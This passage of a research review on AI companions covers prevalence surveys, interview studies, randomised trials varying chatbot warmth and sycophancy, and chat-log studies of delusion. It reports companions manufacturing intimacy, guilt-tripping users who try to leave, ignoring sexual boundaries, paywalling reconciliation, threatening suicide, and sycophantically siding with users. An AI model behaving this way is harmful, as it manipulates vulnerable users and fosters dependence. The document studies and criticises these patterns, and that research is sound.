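Felix's score could be badly misleading because he thinks his companion is a captive woman. Since he doesn't believe he is talking to an AI, he might firmly reject the idea that the AI is conscious, and his delusion would then lower his score.

The questionnaires only partly measure whether AI companions displace human contact. Chen and colleagues report that another 2026 questionnaire, the AI Attachment Scale, includes a dimension called social substitution, and the PUCAI-6 item on conflict and impaired functioning may pick up some withdrawal from friends. But answers collected only once can't show whether the companion replaced those friends or the person began using it after losing them. Asking about relationship status doesn't replace asking about contact, since people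 with and without a human partner had similar scores in the HAABI survey.

None of the AI scales measures threat to other people. Researchers could adapt the scenarios that Wong and colleagues used, for example by asking how acceptable it would be to wait outside the home of an engineer who had changed a companion's personality. Approval of threats was the best predictor of reported stalking among the students. But the students were anonymous and had little to lose by answering honestly, whereas a user planning to confront the engineer would have an obvious reason to lie, especially if the company asked.

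## Surveys, interviews and diaries of people with AI partners

Researchers usually estimate how many people have an AI partner by asking a large sample one or two plain questions instead of using a long questionnaire. For young Americans, the estimates range from about one in ten to one in four, largely because the questions differ.

### How common romantic use is

*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. When asked whether they had ever chatted with "a romantic AI companion that acts like a committed romantic partner", 15% chose "often", the highest of the four possible answers. The scale did not define "often", but Willoughby and colleagues take it to mean at least once a month. Men were more likely than women to choose it, and married people were more likely to than those who were only dating.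 Another 34% had tried such a companion at some point, according to the main text, though the summary gives 20% to 30%.

Other surveys counted different things. Willoughby and colleagues cite a Gallup survey and an earlier survey of their own, Chen and Hiniker cite a school survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, and *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites a figure for companionship of any kind.

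| Survey | People asked | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secret Soulmates* (2026) | Americans aged 18–30 with a human partner | Chatting "often" with a romantic AI companion | 15% |
| Gallup | Young adults aged 18–28 | Using a chatbot as a girlfriend or boyfriend in the past month | 10% |
| Willoughby's 2025 survey | Americans in their 20s | Some regular use of a romantic AI companion | About 25% |
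| Willoughby's 2025 survey | All American adults | Use of a romantic AI companion | About 20% |
| Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) | High-school students | The student, or someone the student knew, had had a romantic relationship with an AI | About 20% |
| US figure in *From Reliance to Overreliance* | All American adults | Using chatbots for companionship | 4% |

If only 4% of American adults use chatbots for companionship, one in five can hardly have a romantic AI companion. Part of the gap is probably the difference between people who have ever tried a companion and people who use one now. The school figure is high because everyone who has heard about one pupil's AI boyfriend could answer "yes".

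The results also depend on who was surveyed. *Secret Soulmates* used online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys, with quotas for sex, region and ethnicity. Panel members may still differ from other people in how readily they try new apps, and a few careless answers can noticeably inflate the figure for an uncommon behaviour. Willoughby and colleagues removed people who failed attention checks or gave the same answer throughout, which should have reduced the effect of careless answers. Their survey also left out single people, so the 15% figure doesn't apply to young adults in general.

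The same group of users can look more or less romantic depending on the measure. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot in their own words as something like a friend, companion or partner. A separate count found romantic terms in 11.8% of those descriptions. Among the 237 people who donated their chats, romantic or intimate role-play appeared in 68% of sessions, though much of that may be fiction, like Marta's role-play with her crime boss. A company that counted romantic messages would therefore find far more "AI partners" than one that asked its users.

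### Companionship and wellbeing

Zhang and colleagues also asked six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad moods, loneliness, support and belonging. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than other users (a coefficient of −0.48), allowing for how intensively they used it. Intensive use in itself was associated with higher wellbeing (0.27). Wellbeing was lowest among people who used the chatbots for companionship and also used them heavily or confided in them a great deal. These combined effects need confirmation, because they appeared when the researchers classified people by their stated main purpose but not when they inferred companionship from the free-text descriptions.

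According to ICT&Health's *AI companions may deepen loneliness among vulnerable users* (2026), the study by Zhang and colleagues appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*. The article linked low wellbeing to companionship use combined with a small social network, but Zhang and colleagues looked for such a combined effect and found no sign of it. People with few close contacts were more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot and had lower wellbeing, but companionship use was associated with lower wellbeing to about the same degree in people with many close contacts. Companionship use also did not appear to make up for a lack of friends.

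A second study, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), tracked how people's Reddit posts changed over time. The researchers searched Reddit's main Replika forum for people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" and found 3,451. They treated each person's first post in any Replika forum as the start of use and collected everything that person had posted on Reddit in the year before and the year after. The final analysis covered nearly 2,000 users, according to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*.

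There were three comparison groups: people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about neither. Yuan and colleagues first estimated how likely each person was to be a Replika user, given their earlier behaviour, and compared people with similar estimates. They then calculated a "difference in differences":

effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

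If expressions of loneliness rose by three points among Replika users and by one point in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be two points. In the actual data, Replika users wrote more about relationships and grief, and their posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

This method controls for lasting differences between the groups, such as a lonelier temperament, but not for events that happened to Replika users at about the time they started. The 18 users the team interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness, grief or relationship breakdown. A man who downloads Replika the week after his divorce would have written more about grief that year even if he had never used the app.

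The measure could also overstate any rise in loneliness, because people who join a forum about companions gain a new place to discuss it and may write about it more without feeling lonelier. The forum search began in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic role-play, so some of the grief may have been about that change. Aalto University describes the work as one of the first causal studies of its kind, but the researchers say it does not settle whether relying on an AI for emotional support helps or harms.

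### Which came first

Companion use would correlate with loneliness even if companions had no effect on anyone. Suppose that 200 people in a town of 1,000 are lonely, and that 30% of the lonely people (60) and 5% of the others (40) start using a companion app. In a survey, 60% of users would be lonely, compared with 16% of non-users. If the app then helped 20 of its lonely users stop being lonely, 40% of users would still be lonely, which is more than twice the 16% rate among non-users.

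*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier or more companionable use at the start had no direct link with wellbeing a year later, after controlling for starting wellbeing and later use. The only links were indirect. People who were deeply involved at the start tended to remain so, and those still involved at the follow-up spent less time with other people in person (coefficients of −0.14 to −0.17). More time with people was associated with higher wellbeing (0.14 to 0.15). Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps gives an indirect effect of only about −0.02.

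The title of that paper attributes the decline to "lower human interaction", but participants reported their time with other people only at the follow-up. The data therefore can't show whether the chatbot displaced friends or people who had lost friends spent more time with the chatbot. Nearly two thirds of the original sample had also dropped out by then. Those who came back had begun with lower wellbeing and lighter use, and the researchers could correct only for the differences they had measured.

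In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) followed more than 2,000 adults from four Western countries for 12 months to test whether chatbot use predicts loneliness and whether loneliness predicts chatbot use. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not predict a loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. Their results are consistent with a loop in which lonely people seek out chatbots and some then become a little lonelier, but the evidence is stronger for the first step than for the second.

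The same difficulty affects findings about couples. In *Secret Soulmates*, 9% of respondents often chatted and often role-played with a romantic companion. After adjustment for age, education and other factors, 28% of this group had a highly stable human relationship, compared with 42% of everyone else. *Secret Soulmates* reports this as a 46% lower likelihood, but 46% is the reduction in the odds; the probability is about a third lower. Good communication was also less common in this group (74% against 82%). High satisfaction was slightly more common, because of satisfaction with physical intimacy.

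The report states in a heading that these companions "decrease the stability" of relationships, but acknowledges in the text below that people in poor relationships may be more likely to seek one. Secrecy could also contribute to the instability, since about 30% of regular users said that their partner knew nothing about the companion. The publishers, the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies, both promote marriage, and the report calls these relationships "counterfeit" before it presents any data. This is a reason to rely on the report's numbers more than on its headings.

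### Sixteen young adults and what their companions wrote

Surveys rarely record what a companion wrote to someone who was trying to leave. Chen and Hiniker came closer in their 2026 study of 16 people aged 18 to 26 from seven countries. They recruited on Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and wrote to people who had publicly described their AI relationships. Each interview lasted about an hour. Thirteen participants then shared parts of their chat history, 12 of them by choosing screenshots to match prompts about key moments, such as a bedtime conversation or a disagreement. Chen and Hiniker call this a diary study, but participants mostly looked back through old chats instead of keeping a daily record.

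Chen and Hiniker sorted their findings into three groups. The first is manufactured intimacy, in which the companion escalates the relationship or claims a shared life. One woman's romance with a general-purpose assistant began when it ended an essay for her by thanking "my human partner". She asked what it meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. A man using ChatGPT set up a scene in which he and the character slept in separate rooms, but the character wrote herself into his bed. An autistic man's companion told him that its own family had disliked its autism too. He found this so helpful that he thought it was worth the $40 he paid.

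The second group is appeals for care and other behaviour that fosters dependence. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking about its worries. Companions also tended to end their messages with another question, even after a conversation had reached a natural end. A woman who planned to delete Replika after her exams had second thoughts while saying goodbye to it. When she logged in again for the study several years later, it said it had missed her. Researchers have also audited such farewells across apps.

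The third group covers violated boundaries, including the jealousy over a human boyfriend described earlier. Two women could not stop their companions from turning ordinary conversations sexual. When one of them objected, her companion replied that sexuality was part of its nature. Another woman's AI boyfriend blocked her whenever they quarrelled. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back, then had to pay for more.

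The Character.AI companion that ordered its user to change her dress also threatened suicide, which frightened her enough that she is wary of trying another AI relationship. But another user had created the character, basing it on a possessive, mentally ill man in a book the woman had not read. The model may have made the threat because it was playing that part faithfully. The platform is still responsible for what it hosts, but the case is poor evidence that anyone designed a companion to threaten suicide.

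Chen and Hiniker call the general problem "relationship-based deceptive patterns". They define these as interface patterns that exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships, so that users act in the product's interest instead of their own. This extends work on "dark patterns", such as a pop-up that makes people feel guilty for declining an offer. The quarrel that led to a paywall fits the definition best, because the user's attempt to repair the relationship directly produced revenue. For most of the other examples, the study shows what the companion wrote and how the user felt, but not why the system produced it. Training that favours warm replies, a user's own instructions or a borrowed character could each produce the same messages.

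Some of the evidence also goes against the claim that these systems "refuse to let go". The woman who had second thoughts about deleting Replika also recalled her companion telling her it might be good to go out and talk to people. A companion on DeepSeek turned down an 18-year-old's declarations of love for three or four days and told her to love someone in the real world, but she kept insisting until it agreed.

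A sample of 16 can show that something happens and how it unfolds, but it is nearly useless for estimating how often. Even if the 16 were a random sample of users, one suicide threat among them would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.2% to 30%. They were not a random sample, since several had already posted about their relationships. The study could also have missed common problems. A problem that affects one user in ten would be absent from a random group of 16 about 19% of the time. The participants chose which chats to share, and the researchers began the analysis with deceptive design already in mind, both of which could have made dramatic exchanges more prominent than they are in ordinary use.

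### How the relationships begin, end and resume

In a second paper from the same interviews, Chen and Hiniker describe the usual course of these relationships in four stages. People began when they were lonely, at odds with their family, under pressure from exams or curious about a fantasy, and several had seen companions on TikTok or YouTube. The relationship deepened because the companion was always available and required little effort. One woman went from chatting two hours a day to chatting from the time she woke until she fell asleep. Another gave up video games and calls with friends to spend her evenings texting her companion.

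Thirteen of the 16 had conflicts with their companion and seven broke up with it, but five of those seven went back. Some breakups followed memory failures or updates, and others came when the original need had passed. One woman started using a companion after a painful breakup with a human partner and deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Her case shows how the correlation in the surveys can arise, since she used a companion while she was unhappy and stopped as she recovered. One man returned after about a year because he was lonely again. For others, leaving itself seemed to cause distress, and one woman could not last more than a few days without her companion.

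Participants credited their companions with substantial benefits. One took her medication more regularly, another learned to say she was angry before she lost her temper, and a third arrived at college with enough confidence to make friends. But a student skipped classes to chat, and a woman who had grown used to constant validation found it harder to comfort other people. One man stopped his anxiety medication and therapy after his companion helped him manage stress. He considers this a success, but a clinician might need more information before agreeing.

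The second paper also describes an experience close to delusion. A man cycling home in tears thought he heard something behind him, and his first thought was that his companion had come into the real world to find him. He stopped and looked around for a long time. In the interview he called this a fixation he had developed, so unlike Felix, he could question the belief afterwards.

### Sorting reliance from harm

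*From Reliance to Overreliance* bases its taxonomy on 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, rather than on interviews, which depend on what people remember and choose to tell. The paper lists 14 behaviours related to emotional over-reliance, such as deferring to the AI's judgement or claiming that only the AI meets one's needs. It separately lists 35 relational harms, to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. Three to five people coded each history and kept only the labels that a majority accepted.

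At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the histories, but at least one harm appeared in only 10.5% (12 people). The first figure is not a rate of over-reliance, because the list includes sharing details of one's private life and treating the AI as a genuine companion. One user was counted for asking a character about its life as a spy. Five histories contained 61% of all the messages that showed these behaviours, so an average would describe few of the users.

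The harms vary greatly in seriousness. One man told his Replika that his wife had cheated on him, and was distraught when it responded by asking his name. A better reply could have prevented this. A woman with a romantic companion wrote that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, which is closer to the caregiving trap that De Freitas describes. The researchers tried to exclude pure role-play, but one of the 12 harm cases still centres on a fictional breakup. Thirteen of the 35 harms never appeared. Some may be rare, but chat histories also record harms such as lost sleep or neglected friends only if the user mentions them.

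### When the company changes the companion

When a company changes a companion app for all its users on the same day, it creates something close to an experiment. Users did not choose the date, so personal troubles such as divorce or loneliness are unlikely to explain why thousands of them became distressed in the same week. Researchers can compare users before and after the change, and ideally also compare them with users of an app that stayed the same.

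Replika abruptly removed erotic role-play in February 2023. Pang and colleagues recount that moderators of its Reddit forum pinned suicide hotlines to the page and that users described grief like that of losing a human partner. The backlash helped bring the feature back for existing users. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in 2025, restored it after protests and withdrew it again in 2026. Pang and colleagues write that millions called for GPT-4o's return. According to research cited by Chen and Hiniker, people who saw a model as a companion could experience its withdrawal as betrayal, cruelty or even a death.

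These accounts show that some users were badly hurt, but they are weak as measurements. A pinned hotline is evidence that moderators were worried, but not of how many people were at risk. The people who demanded GPT-4o's return included some who had lost a partner and others who preferred its writing. Those who post are also likely to be the most upset, while users who moved on easily don't appear in these accounts. Reports about the closure of the Soulmate app are slightly more detailed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* cites reports of anxiety and disturbed sleep as well as grief, but these too came from people willing to describe their loss.

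Recovery is even harder to judge. Replika and OpenAI both reversed their first decisions, which presumably relieved many users but also kept researchers from seeing how they would have coped had the loss been permanent. To measure recovery, researchers would need to question the same users repeatedly after a permanent loss, including users who had left the forums.

One of Chen and Hiniker's participants, the 18-year-old with the DeepSeek companion, opened the app one day and found part of their conversation gone. After an update, she could no longer open the chat at all. She wrote to the company and kept checking, and was hurt again each time she found nothing. Another woman wondered after every update whether her companion was still himself or a different model with his memories.

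Most participants blamed the company or its regulators for such changes, not the companion, and sometimes the companion encouraged this. One woman's companion, which ran on Claude, had told her that it would love her forever, and that if a Claude ever turned cold, she should tell that Claude it was not hers. After a safety update, the companion began to refuse intimate conversation. When she confronted it, it replied that "they" could adjust its parameters at any time and shut down some of its neurons. She argued with it as she might with a partner who had broken a promise, and nothing in her account suggests a delusion. But Felix could read the same reply as a message from someone held captive.

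## Randomised trials of warm and relationship-seeking chatbots

Surveys have not shown whether AI companions make people lonely or whether people who are already lonely are more likely to use them. A randomised trial can help because researchers assign people to chatbots at random, so a later difference between the groups that is too large to be luck should come from the chatbots. But researchers can't assign people to fall in love. In most trials so far, ordinary volunteers talked to a chatbot for a few minutes a day and then reported how they felt, with some given a warmer or more agreeable chatbot than others.

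### A dial for relationship-seeking

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied a single chatbot trait, which they called relationship-seeking, in small steps. A relationship-seeking model jokes, simulates emotion, claims experiences it hasn't had, discloses more about itself over time and acts as if it were invested in the user. The team came largely from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, and its lead author had also led the paper on social reward hacking.

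To control the trait, the researchers used a steering vector. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every piece of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which the researchers add at one layer:

new activations = old activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) sets its strength. The team trained v on almost 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted v so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding ones more likely.

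Kirk and colleagues applied the vector to Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internals outsiders can modify, at five strengths (λ = −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1). At −1 the model was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it was very warm and sociable. A check with 297 people confirmed that relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ while the replies stayed coherent.

A written instruction to be warm would have been simpler, but participants could have overridden it by asking the model to be less friendly. In simulated conversations, that request lowered an instructed model's relationship-seeking score by about four points on a ten-point scale but barely changed the scores of strongly steered models.

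The main trial had 2,028 participants, recruited to match the British adult population. Each talked to one randomly assigned version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial also randomised whether they discussed emotional and personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could see their earlier conversations. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one conversation and answered the final questions a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other, so comparisons between the trials are weaker than comparisons within them.

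### Liking and wanting

The table compares people whose model had a positive λ with those whose model had a negative λ. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Average difference | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Advantage fell from 11 points to 4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | Advantage shrank |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (no clear difference) | Stable |
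| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Fell in all groups, faster at higher λ |
| Separation distress | +6.0 | Rose 1.9 points a week on average, faster at higher λ |
| Seeing it as a friend, not a tool | +14.5 | Stable after the first week |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Measured only before and after |

With each session, people found the warm models 0.17 points less engaging and the cold models, which made no effort to befriend them, 0.19 points more engaging. The gap therefore narrowed by 0.36 points per session, or nearly 7 points between the first session and the twentieth.

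Addiction researchers distinguish "liking" an experience (the pleasure it gives) from "wanting" it (the drive to have it again). The two usually go together, but a gambler may crave the next bet while enjoying it less and less. Kirk and colleagues think their participants showed a mild version of this. The appeal of the relationship-seeking models faded, while separation distress, measured as sadness when the week's conversations ended, went up. They point out that excitement also fades in a healthy marriage as attachment deepens, but they were concerned that participants also felt less and less understood.

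The evidence that wanting grew is weaker than the evidence that liking faded. Most of the rise in distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and distress rose with the cold models too. Participants could have been sad that a pleasant month was ending without craving more time with the chatbot. Distress rose only 0.6 points a week faster for each unit increase in λ. The average difference of 6 points and the greater intention to seek AI companionship, which a single conversation did not produce, are firmer evidence of attachment.

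The researchers also looked for a sign of attachment that did not rely on ratings. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye. After a month of conversations, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% after a single conversation. But users of warm models were no more likely overall to say goodbye than users of cold ones, because farewells were also common at the coldest setting. Those participants may have been curious about how such a formal system would respond. About 16% of them felt more negative about it afterwards.

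Kirk and colleagues then sorted participants by whether their own liking and wanting had risen or fallen. In 23.4%, liking fell while distress rose, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation". For every 20 people who had a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, about one more showed this pattern. For a warm model and emotional topics, compared with a cold model and politics, the figure was one in 12. Epidemiologists call this the number needed to harm:

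number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

One in 12 is therefore a difference of about 8 percentage points. "Harm" is too strong a word for it, because small changes in two sets of ratings were enough to put someone in this group, and nobody had to show the impaired control or damage to their life that Yan uses to define dependence.

The warm models had no detectable effect on mental health or social life. The team combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection into an emotional health score and a social health score. Warm and cold models differed by −0.02 standard deviations on the first and 0.05 on the second, and the margins of error extend to average effects of little more than a tenth of a standard deviation. Warm models raised people's mood during a conversation by about 3 points out of 100, but this effect shrank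 over the month.

The topic made slightly more difference. People who talked about emotional matters ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than people who talked about politics. Judging by the single-conversation trial, the politics group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same. People who talked about their feelings may therefore have missed a benefit without their emotional health getting worse.

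Giving the model memory did not affect its appeal, although 84% of participants whose model had memory noticed that the conversations were personalised. Memory made the model seem slightly more like a friend, by 3 points. It may have added little because the warm models already gave an impression of personal knowledge. Participants rated them as more personalised even when the models had no access to earlier chats. The model also had at most four weeks of short conversations to remember. A companion that can recall a user's divorce from two years ago might have a stronger effect.

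### Choosing λ

The effects did not simply grow with λ. Kirk and colleagues fitted the ratings of appeal with a curve of the form

rating = a + bλ + cλ² + dλ³,

where b was positive and c and d were negative, so the curve climbs through zero and then bends down. Appeal, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people feel at robots that look almost human. Because they tested only five strengths, the true peak could lie some way to either side of 0.5. It is also an average. Someone who went looking for an AI girlfriend might prefer a stronger dose than someone who signed up for a study.

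Model developers seem to have moved towards this peak. Kirk and colleagues gave 100 prompts to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and another model scored the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year. The median model from 2025 scored about as high as Llama would at λ = 0.28. The comparison rests on single replies and doesn't cover models from 2026, but it suggests that general assistants had become more relationship-seeking without anyone asking them to play a partner.

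A designer who tests each version of a new chatbot for a day and keeps the one users find most engaging will probably choose a λ near 0.5, which is also where attachment is strongest. Her test would also exaggerate the advantage of warmth, because it would capture only the first session's 11-point gap, which shrinks to 4 points by the twentieth session. Ordinary preference training has the same weakness.

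If she wants users to become less attached, she can set λ below zero. The chatbot would be less appealing at first but no less helpful, and the loss of appeal would shrink as users got used to its colder manner. The trial can't show whether her users would stay that long, because its participants were paid to take part and her users can leave.

She could also weaken attachment by raising λ to 1, but the harms would outweigh the benefit. Participants' belief that AI is really conscious rose linearly with λ, so the warmest model strengthened it most. The model's sycophancy score also rose, from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = +1.5, so a warmer model would be more likely to agree with a user who had a delusion like Felix's.

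The rise in sycophancy also makes it unclear how much of the attachment came from warmth and how much from agreement. Sycophancy can't fully explain the attachment, since it kept rising between 0.5 and 1 while attachment fell.

### Voice, topic and time spent

MIT and OpenAI ran a trial of similar length, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with one type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked). A typical personal prompt was a request for help reflecting on what the participant was most grateful for.

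Among people who used the chatbot for the same amount of time, those with either voice ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on it than those who used text. These advantages faded among heavier users, and heavy use of the neutral voice was associated with less socialising than heavy use of text. But comparing people at equal amounts of use partly undoes the randomisation, because the voices made people use the chatbot for longer (6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text). Someone who talked for only four minutes a day despite having an engaging voice may differ from someone who typed for four minutes. The safest conclusion is that a more expressive voice did not obviously make people more dependent, though many would have expected it to.

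People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their scores at the start. The trial did not randomise how long people used the chatbot, so, as in the surveys, growing loneliness could have led to heavier use. Even heavy users spent little time with the chatbot by the standards of people with AI partners. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28.

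Across all nine groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the month. Because every group used the chatbot, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or the time of year caused either change.

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from the same trial. Participants said at the start and the end whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among people assigned to personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among people who could choose their topics, the same preferences fell by 5.4% and rose by 9.5%, and they hardly changed among people who discussed impersonal topics. Because the trial assigned topics at random, this is better evidence of an effect than the findings on heavy use.

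In Fang and colleagues' analysis, the group assigned personal topics scored lower on emotional dependence than the group with a free choice of topics, but was slightly lonelier. People can apparently come to prefer a chatbot as a confidant without feeling that they need it, so "dependence" does not describe this preference very well.

### When the chatbot only agrees

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) varied sycophancy directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which covers three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic model or one that did not simply take their side. After eight turns, the people with the sycophantic model felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the model more and were more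 willing to use it again.

In another experiment, people read replies about an imagined quarrel, and the researchers varied the tone separately from the content. A warm, human-like tone made no difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the reply agreed with them made a large difference to both. If the same holds for companions, a cooler persona that takes the user's side in every argument with her husband would damage the marriage as much as a loving one that does the same. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may explain the effect of agreement.

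The "dependence" in this title again means only trust and a wish to return after one conversation. In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI at all. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, such as whether to end a friendship.

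By the end, people who used the sycophantic version were a little less satisfied with their real social contacts than people who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), though they spent just as much time with others. They also felt almost as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives. Ibrahim and colleagues think they were less satisfied because friends who need things explained to them look worse beside a chatbot that never seems to. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, so the result needs repeating. The three versions of the chatbot did not affect emotional wellbeing differently.

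None of these chatbots remembered earlier conversations or played a romantic partner, so this kind of effect requires neither memory nor a romantic role. In a separate experiment by the same team, people who had one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a confidant understand them. The effect was stronger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner, which casts some doubt on the idea that chatbots compete mainly with romantic partners.

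### A companion, and two weeks without AI

In a 21-day trial summarised by De Freitas, Guingrich and Graziano came closer to ordinary companion use by assigning 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships, and four weeks after the trial the word games had proved more habit-forming. People who wanted more social contact tended to see the companion as more human. Those who did see it as more human reported a greater effect on their dealings with other people, but this link is correlational.

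The result counts against any claim that a few weeks with a companion will make most people lonely or dependent, but it can't exclude smaller effects. A simple comparison of two equal groups from a sample of 183 would need a true difference of about 0.4 standard deviations for an 80% chance of detecting it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the wider research as similarly mixed. Some studies find that chatbots reduce loneliness, others find no measurable effect on dependence or social health, and several link heavy companion use to more loneliness.

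Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, blocked AI assistants in the browsers of 625 American ChatGPT users for either 14 days or one day. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after the block ended. Mood and general wellbeing did not measurably change.

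Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of the participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected, so these were not companion users. Some participants said they had asked relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT, such as recipes. If AI does displace human contact, it may do so partly by removing small reasons to talk to people, and making a chatbot less affectionate would not prevent that.

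The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Participants knew which group they were in, and those who stayed off AI for two weeks earned a bonus of $80, compared with $5.71 for one day. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although Zhao and colleagues got similar results after correcting for this. The benefit was no larger for people who used AI for more minutes a day, although Fang and colleagues' findings on heavy use suggested it might be. It was larger for people with older accounts.

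### The users these trials miss

Zhao and colleagues accepted only people who were willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Owen would probably have refused to give up "Iris" for that, and Dana might have agreed and then gone back to her companion, as she has four times. The other trials did not exclude people like Owen and Dana so directly, but they recruited few of them. In Fang and colleagues' sample, 72% had never used a companion chatbot. In the main Oxford trial, a third had used some kind of AI for companionship or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily.

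The trial participants also spent little time with their chatbots. Twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to 100 to 200 minutes in a month, whereas one of the women Chen and Hiniker interviewed spent two hours a day with her companion before her use increased. The trial participants also didn't choose their chatbot's character, write its backstory or decide to come back to it, and these choices may be a large part of how people fall in love with a persona.

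Kirk and colleagues looked for people who might be more susceptible. Participants with poorer social health at the start found the AI less engaging, but later wanted more AI companionship in future. People who already used AI heavily reported much more separation distress, by 11 points. But these groups responded more strongly to every version of the chatbot. In 104 tests, the researchers found no reliable sign that any group was especially sensitive to the combination of a relationship-seeking model and emotional topics. Such tests need large samples, so the study could have missed a real difference.

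The most serious harms are too rare for trials of this size to detect. If one user in 10,000 developed a delusion about a chatbot in a given month, and a warmer persona doubled that risk, a trial with 1,000 people in each group would most likely have no cases. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the doubling, researchers would need more than 200,000 people in each group. Only a company comparing versions of its product across its own users could easily reach that number, and it would still have to notice the delusions.

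## Conversation logs, reports of harm and court cases

Delusions and violence are too rare to detect in trials of ordinary size, so researchers have to start with people who have already come to harm. Their chat histories can show, message by message, what a chatbot wrote before the harm occurred. Like case reports, these histories can't be used to estimate how common such harm is.

### Nineteen chat histories

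*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (March 2026), a Stanford-led study, uses the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot or whose families reported it. Some participants answered a public call, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who say AI has harmed them. Journalists had already written about several of the participants. The researchers kept only logs that showed signs of delusion, so the study can't be used to estimate how many harmed users become delusional.

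The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One person's log accounts for 31% of the messages, and two people's logs account for nearly half.

The researchers read samples of the logs and wrote 28 codes, each describing something a message might do, such as express romantic interest or claim that the chatbot has feelings. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then read every message along with the three before it and scored how well each code fitted, from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the threshold was 9 or more for codes about self-harm and violence.

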